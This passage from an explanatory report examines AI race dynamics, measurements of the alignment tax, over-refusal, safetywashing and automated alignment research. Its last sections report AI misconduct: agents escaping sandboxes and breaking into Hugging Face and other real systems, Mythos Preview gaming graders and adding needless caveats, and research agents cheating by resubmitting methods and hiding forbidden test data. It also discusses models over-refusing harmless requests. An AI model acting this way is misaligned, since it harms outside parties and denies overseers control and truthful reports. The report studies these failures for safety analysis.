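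With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the intermediate range, with a risk of 0.9. By their formulas, if the firms start level, each gets 0.40 times its initial profit rate when both pace and 0.345 times when both race. A firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.340 times if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

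In that range the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh don't study rhetoric, but their result suggests that the race frame could create some of the conflict it describes. Racing is the best response for executives who hear every day that their rivals will never slow down, and believe it, but pacing would be their best response if they believed that their rivals would match a slowdown. The frame could not have this effect at low risk, because the firms would race whatever they believed about each other.

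Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capability can. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally before its rival sees it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. At intermediate risk, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information was dangerous, because teams choose once and cannot react, so all they can learn is that a rival is close. In a continuing race, information also lets each firm check that the other is keeping to the slower pace.

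The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so the model may understate real firms' willingness to slow down, or perhaps overstate it. Pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to the public, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. But firms that cared only about profits would have no reason to slow down to avoid a disaster that hurt the public and left them in business.

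### Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a numerical model of the race during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs spends 5% of its compute on safety, chooses what share to spend on capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies the odds of beating it by 2.5.

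In Gan's model, three racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule instead set one share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06%, close to a halt. The labs would still finish, in 69 months, because their stock of compute doubles every six months. The probability of catastrophe would be about 6%.

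The labs go faster than they would under the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The rest of what a catastrophe would destroy belongs to its rivals. Gan measures the importance of the contest by removing these two causes one at a time. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the result under the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the total fall.

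The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. When a lab ignores two-thirds of the danger it causes, any private reason to hurry has three times as much effect, including the prize. Gan repeats the exercise for a less dangerous takeoff, in which racing labs face a 25% probability of catastrophe:

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
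|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

So the contest could account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the gap, depending on the order and on how dangerous the takeoff is. The 91% figure is the highest of the six.

Gan also asks what would happen if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most the requirement allows. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also set the labs' speed. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. This would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the cases he tests with more productive safety research, the labs' extra speed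 cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. Most of the benefit remains, which qualifies the claim that developers will cancel out any safety improvement by going faster.

The inputs are scenario judgments, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs will choose it. The 18 months is therefore built into the model. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on further assumptions about compute growth and about how much safer AI becomes with each month of safety research. If the labs learned nothing from that research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

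Gan tests many of these choices, and the model fails under some of them. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose a 50% share. Impatience and the danger they don't count already push them past that share, and the contest explains none of the gap at that boundary. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5–10%, though these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed, which he argues should be higher. Still, a reader who accepts the lower figures has little reason to think that the prize drives the race.

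### An experiment with people in place of equations

All these models assume that developers calculate well. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported how 338 people recruited online behaved in a simple race. Each participant played a company competing with one other company, and in each round both chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round:

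| Your choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that company had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a company that was unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% chance of a setback in the 90% group.

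Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They later added a group with a 10% maximum to test whether a bigger difference would appear at low risk.

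They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so. Among participants who were level in the race and had played safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Participants who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later. Participants who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

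Of the two main patterns, the result about the rival's last move is stronger, because it holds in every version of the analysis. The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less robust. After a round in which both sides played safe, it is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for first-round choices. It also seems to depend on the participant's own last move. After a round in which the participant was unsafe and the rival was safe, the coefficients imply that being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play rather than less.

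These patterns came from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that they are associations, not causes, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one, or whether competition led them to choose unsafe development. Some may simply have wanted the money, since unsafe development paid at least twice as much per round whatever the rival did.

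Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. The experiment therefore did not test whether developers take too much risk because others bear part of it. It does provide some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, which would make one developer's shortcut more dangerous than it looks by itself.

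### The assumptions that create the trade-off

Armstrong and colleagues build in the trade-off between safety and speed by defining a team's score as capability minus safety, so every precaution slows the team down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a limited budget, so it can't spend the same money on both safety and speed. In the experiment, the rules make unsafe development faster. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't choose a level of safety and can reduce the danger only by waiting. These assumptions aren't flaws, since the researchers built the models to find out what follows if safety slows developers down, but they mean that nobody can cite the models as evidence that it does.

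Jensen and colleagues leave open whether safety and capability conflict. In their model θ can be low or even negative, in which case the safety tax (their term for the alignment tax) is small or absent. They suggest this might happen when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

Customers who reward safety could let the leading team take more precautions, as a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. Suppose that each unit of safety still lowers a team's score by one unit, but sales restore half a unit. The second team must now cut its precautions twice as much to overtake, so the leader can maintain twice as much safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If sales restored the full unit, cutting safety would bring no advantage and the conflict would disappear.

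But customers can reward only the kind of safety they notice. A business will probably drop an AI system that deletes its files. It is much less likely to drop one for slightly raising everyone's risk of a catastrophe, since one customer's decision hardly affects that risk and most of the harm would fall on others. Some of the trade-off remains even with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues point out that a maker still has to decide whether to allow self-driving only on motorways or also on city streets, where the car is more useful but harder to make safe. Market pressure therefore probably removes much of the conflict over reliability but little of the conflict over rare disasters.

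### What changes when a rule binds everyone

A rule that applies to both teams addresses the competitive part of the problem directly. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the two teams end up with safety of 0.4 if there is no rule. That outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the second team. If a rule requires both to keep safety at 0.9, both scores fall, but the leader is still ahead by 0.2 and still wins. The outcome is now worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.45 to the second team, so both are better off. In this example, safety carried a competitive penalty only because the other team might not match it.

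The leader cannot get this result alone. If it raised its own safety to 0.9 without a rule, the second team would overtake it with safety of just under 0.7, and the leader would end up with about 0.35 instead of 0.4. Gan similarly finds that when one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35% research. The industry then gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if the rule bound all three.

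The same arithmetic shows why such a rule needs inspectors. With both teams at 0.9, the second team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and get about 0.7 instead of 0.45. The rule makes everyone better off if everyone obeys it, but it also makes cheating more rewarding. Voluntary pledges have the same weakness, and Gan concludes that labs would not keep one about speed.

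A common rule keeps developers from losing ground by taking the precautions it requires, but they can shift their competition to whatever it doesn't cover. In Gan's model, every lab must meet a 25% safety requirement, yet the risk stays above 50% because the labs are still free to race on capability research. He argues that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, would let the race continue for the same reason.

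Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs to the coordinated pace, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its own research created. He treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs would publish late, keep some work private, and hand their findings to foreign rivals.

Even a well-enforced rule leaves two conflicts in place. First, it delays more capable systems. In Gan's model the common rule lengthens the takeoff by more than four years, and his calculation leaves out what patients, businesses and other users would lose by waiting. Second, the rule may not reach every developer. An American law, for example, might not cover Chinese companies. If Chinese developers are close behind, American firms that the law requires to be careful are at a disadvantage against them, even though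 they no longer are against each other. If Chinese developers are far behind, the leaders have room to be careful, just as a large lead allows more safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

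## Measurements of what safety training costs a model

The race models do not settle whether safety training makes an AI model worse at its tasks. Researchers can measure this by testing a model before and after the training. The results apply to individual models and cannot show whether safety training causes a firm to lose customers or a country to lose its lead.

### How researchers measure the alignment tax

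The simplest measure is the fall in a capability score. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a proposal for making reasoning models safer, uses this definition:

change in reasoning = score after safety training − score before safety training

Safety training imposes a tax only if it lowers a model's general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That definition assumes the answer by ruling out a model that loses nothing.

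Test scores don't measure the computing time that safety training uses or any delay it causes to a release. They can also miss over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, as the clumsy filter in the invented example did with chemistry homework.

The measured effect of safety training also depends on which model researchers use for comparison. A raw language model has only learned to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Training it both to answer helpfully and to refuse dangerous requests could raise its test scores overall, even if the refusal training alone would lower them. To isolate the effect of the refusal training, researchers need to compare the result with a model trained only to be helpful.

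### Early results on language models

Researchers at Anthropic reported that modest steps to make large models helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise their performance (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). OpenAI soon found a clear loss in performance, and then found a way to repair most of it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. The researchers then trained the model to give answers that the contractors would rank highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation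 from French to English.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses on every test by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the new training. On one test, HellaSwag, the model scored higher than GPT-3, but it still scored lower on translation and two reading comprehension tests. The researchers also tried penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, but this worked less well. The size of the losses therefore depended on the training method as well as on the goal.

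The training took little computing power. The final stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The drop in test scores may not have mattered much to users. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and the kinds of task that public tests usually cover made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

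But InstructGPT is a limited test of safety, because it was trained mainly to follow instructions. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. A model that does what users ask is more useful, but also more dangerous when a user wants to cause harm.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added training against harmful answers. Small models showed what the researchers called severe alignment taxes, or losses in capability. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) did better than their raw versions on tests with no worked examples in the prompt, and about as well when the prompt included examples. Bai and colleagues point out that studying only the small models could have led to the wrong conclusion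 about large ones.

These comparisons used raw models, so the gain combines the effects of training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Another experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to isolating the conflict. They trained preference models, which predict which of two answers people would choose. Models trained mainly on judgements about helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Models trained on both kinds of judgement could do both tasks, and larger models performed better across different mixtures of the two. The two goals therefore conflicted, but more capable models learned more easily when each should apply.

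### A worked example from reasoning models

The reassuring results of 2022 did not fully hold for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. In one set, the model's thinking was always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other set, SafeChain, the model reasoned at length before refusing.

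They then gave each version three tests of mathematics and science, and 1,000 new harmful questions. A separate moderation model judged whether the answers were harmful. All the figures are percentages:

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
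| With short refusals added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With reasoned refusals added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5, a drop of 30.9 points that left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7.1 points. For each percentage point reduction in harmful answers, the reasoning score fell by about half a point with the short refusals and a quarter of a point with the reasoned ones.

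The table also shows that reasoning training reduced safety. It raised the average score by 22.6 points but more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Developers who measure only the capability lost in safety training will miss this earlier loss of safety.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, and the loss in capability varied widely. After training on reasoned refusals, one model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell by only one point, while its harmful answers dropped from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model lost eight points on the same test and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before and 30.5% after. The researchers suspect that the first model lost little because the SafeChain examples came from a closely related model and resembled its own reasoning.

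They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports using reinforcement learning at this stage to improve safety and reasoning together. SafeChain had also found that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Some of the differences are also small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three answers. But chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on a test of 500 problems.

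Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts. One group used an existing reasoning model to generate safety examples and kept only the good ones. Another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning so that safety training could not change them. A third found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. This need not contradict the result for short refusals, because those refusals were one fixed sentence that the model repeated whatever the question, while these examples still included some reasoning.

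*SAVeR$^2$* proposes a three-step method intended to improve safety without reducing general capability. The model first learns to think about safety as it reasons. The researchers then select training examples of moderate difficulty. Finally, the model practises on them by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a computer can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, earlier methods reduced the loss of capability caused by safety training, but a slight loss remained. The best method tested in one study of ordinary language models was merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model.

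### Refusals of harmless requests, and filters

A low rate of harmful answers can hide over-refusal. One question Huang and colleagues used to illustrate their results was "what is the f word in spanish?" They counted answering it as a safety failure and refusing as a success, though plenty of language learners and translators would want to know. They did not measure how often the safer models refused harmless questions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score in their experiment, and the problem would show up only in the reasoning tests.

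Over-caution can also make an answer useless. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told the contractors to reward humility. The reading and translation tests would not have detected this.

Many developers add a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Adding one does not change the main model's parameters, so testing that model before and after would show no alignment tax. However, the classifier also blocks some users' harmless requests, and the company must pay for the extra computing.

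When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so more than 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 95 dangerous requests could have led to.

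Better design can reduce the computing that safety checks need. Suppose a thorough check needs half as much computing as the answer itself. Running it on every request would increase the total computing by 50%. If a quick filter that adds 1% ran on every request and sent the most suspicious 2% to the thorough check, the total increase would be about 2%. But a dangerous request that the filter misses would never reach the thorough check.

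Bai and colleagues tried a different kind of filter, which flags requests unlike the ordinary ones it was given. It rejected most strange and harmful requests, even when given few or no harmful examples. This is useful against new kinds of misuse, but the filter may also reject unusual requests from specialists.

### The balance between safety and capabilities

So far the worry has been that safety work lowers capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) raises the opposite concern, that researchers increase capability in the name of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 50 on a safety test and 60 on a capability test. One method turns it into model B, which scores 70 on safety and 60 on capability, and another turns it into model C, which scores 70 on safety and 80 on capability. On these two measures, C is a Pareto improvement over B.

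Hendrycks and Mazeika would still regard B as the clearer gain for safety, because the safety test may not measure the extra damage C could do if people misused it or lost control of it. They call C's extra 20 points a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect on general capability. They ask researchers to measure how any new method affects both safety and general capability, and to improve the balance between them. More cautious researchers would choose methods that do not affect general capability.

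They sometimes describe the balance as a ratio. A literal ratio would not work, because it would depend on the arbitrary scales of the two tests. Their practical advice is sounder, because a reader who sees both scores can at least tell B from C.

One objection is that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on plenty of neglected safety problems, and that the rest of the field will advance capability anyway. Their reply is persuasive about how one more safety researcher should spend their time, but it offers less guidance to a company that trains the most capable models and does safety research on them.

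Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that their proposal does not set safety research against capabilities research. They call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive and want safety and capabilities researchers to work together, as security engineers do with other software engineers.

### Safetywashing

If many supposed safety tests mostly measure capability, developers can improve their safety scores simply by training larger models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study that Hendrycks co-wrote, set out to discover how common this is. Safetywashing is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

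1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those tests along which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.

3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

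On every test, a higher score means a safer model. These are some of the results:

| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round safety training) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
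| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, the first three are hardly distinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined, including GPQA, correlate strongly with general capability. GPQA's creators promoted it as a way to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, yet Huang and colleagues used it to measure the capability lost in safety training.

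The choice of formula can decide whether a test mainly measures safety or capability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure, depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A developer who reported only the Brier score could claim that a model had become more honest about its uncertainty when it had just learned more facts.

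A high correlation means that a better score is weak evidence of any special safety work. The property may still matter, since people benefit from models that repeat fewer misconceptions. But if the test measures the property well, more capable models will probably have more of it anyway, and safety researchers can spend their time on something else. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

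The correlations also can't measure the alignment tax, because they compare different models instead of one model before and after safety training. Suppose three companies' models complete 40, 60 and 80 tasks and pass 50, 60 and 70 safety checks. Capability and safety are perfectly correlated, but safety training might still have made each model pass ten more checks and complete five fewer tasks. The correlation could also arise because richer companies spend more on both.

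The sample is also limited to 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. With so few models, any correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be chance, so the results for stereotypes and jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is much stronger, but the test nearly guarantees it, because it counts correct answers about dangerous science against a model and more capable models know more science. The result still weakens the hope that models become safer as they become more capable, since the same growth in knowledge that improves TruthfulQA scores makes a model more useful to someone building a weapon.

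### Kinds of alignment that pull apart

The tests that Ren and colleagues examined relate to capability in different ways partly because they measure different things. In *Position*, a conceptual paper from June 2026, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three goals that the word "alignment" covers and argue that these can conflict. An AI system might count as aligned if it reliably does what its developers want, if it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or if it does not pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover.

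People who fear harm from incompetent AI systems want them to make fewer mistakes. For example, someone worried about misinformation would welcome a model that states fewer falsehoods as fact. People who fear a takeover worry that a competent system will pursue the wrong goals. To them, a model that better understands the world and its own situation may be more dangerous unless its developers add specific countermeasures, because it could deceive its overseers more effectively.

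Sycophancy raises a similar problem. A model with more accurate knowledge can more easily correct a user who believes a pseudoscientific theory, but that knowledge could also help it understand its own situation. Progress on one kind of alignment can therefore set back another, so two people who work on AI safety may give a politician opposite answers about whether safety conflicts with capability.

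The most serious objection that Jha and colleagues consider is that such conflicts are rare in practice. They accept that some measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data, serve several goals at once, but say nobody has made a positive case that the goals broadly agree. They have not measured how often the goals conflict either, and propose that others do so, for instance by testing whether methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need for deception.

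Whether safety and capability goals conflict probably depends on the method. A developer can reduce hallucination by giving a model more knowledge, which makes it more capable, or by teaching it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, which doesn't necessarily. The conflict that Jha and colleagues describe is much more convincing in the first case. Developers may also have to choose between training a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable and keeping that reasoning as readable evidence of its intentions, because the training can teach the model to hide its intentions.

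### Using capable AI to make other models safer

More capable AI systems may also help safety if they can do some of the research. Daniel Castro argued this without measurements, and researchers at Anthropic provided some in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

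Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model. Training could take about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents used the scores to improve their next attempt. They continued for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed, so a model that went from 40% to 85% on a test closed three-quarters of the gap. If the result on any one test did not improve, the method's overall score was zero.

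The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further experiment, a different agent model trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model's alignment scores on these ten faults came close to those of the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check removed some of the agents' proposals and some of the 30 ideas the team had collected from 28 experienced safety researchers. For three of the seven faults those researchers addressed, none of their ideas both passed the check and improved every safety test.

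These failures help to explain why people disagree about the alignment tax. Many plausible safety methods reduce capability or fail to work, so a developer who tries one or two may well conclude that the conflict is unavoidable. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and could discard those that visibly reduced capability. Their success suggests that these small models were well short of the best attainable combinations of safety and capability, at least as measured by three capability tests.

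The check allowed small losses, however. It rejected a method only if the whole margin of error around the trained model's score lay below that of the original. On a test of 500 questions where the model gets about 70% right, the margin is roughly four points either way, so a method that lowered the score by three points would pass. This fits the paper's statement that the methods "largely" preserved capability, but Anthropic's summary says that they worked without degrading it. The check also ignored gains in capability, so it can't be used to distinguish Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B from model C, or to answer the question that Jha and colleagues raise about hallucination.

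The agents had an advantage in the comparison with human researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. They present the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, which makes this division attractive.

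Other projects in 2026 had similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents did better than people at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. This task is closer to the problem of controlling systems more capable than their overseers. All of this research has links to Anthropic, which sells the agents' underlying models, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

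Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden test data. The monitors could catch this because the rules were clear and the faults were easy to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects to automating this research because an agent's mistakes might go unnoticed on problems where people cannot reliably judge the answer. Chen and colleagues chose well-understood faults partly to avoid this danger, so their results provide little evidence about whether more capable agents could safely work on problems that no existing test can score.

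## What AI companies did when safety work cost them time

Safety work can delay a developer even if it doesn't lower the finished model's scores. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, halted training runs, moved engineers to security work and held models back. Their accounts of these decisions are the most direct evidence so far of what a firm with rivals gives up for safety. Both companies were raising money and asking for new rules at the time, so they had reasons to describe the delays in a flattering way.

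### Promises with an exception for rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than new products.

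Unlike that pledge, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, mentions competitors. The framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous capability requires, and OpenAI may now adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. It reasoned that its own precautions prevent less harm once a rival's unguarded system is available.

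Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by promising to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

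Both companies were describing the problem in the race models, where a precaution that is worthwhile if every firm takes it can be a mistake for a firm that takes it alone. But Anthropic's argument is easier to abuse, because it rests on a forecast of what rivals would do during a pause, and a company can nearly always predict that at least one of them will continue. OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released something, which outsiders can observe.

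In the event, both companies paused in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to agree.

### What they stopped, and for how long

Anthropic's delays began months before the summer's accidents. In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to get high scores from its graders instead of doing its tasks. The model wrote notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training to undo this. By spring the company was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating or did not work.

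Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these moves alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic says the effort began in early April. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

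Over the same period Anthropic held Mythos back from release. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article highly critical of the company, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They used an unknown software flaw to escape from their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

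OpenAI responded by stopping all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The attack was one reason for these measures. Another was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. That would put it at the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework.

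OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the training environments it considered riskier. It told Axios it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

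On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

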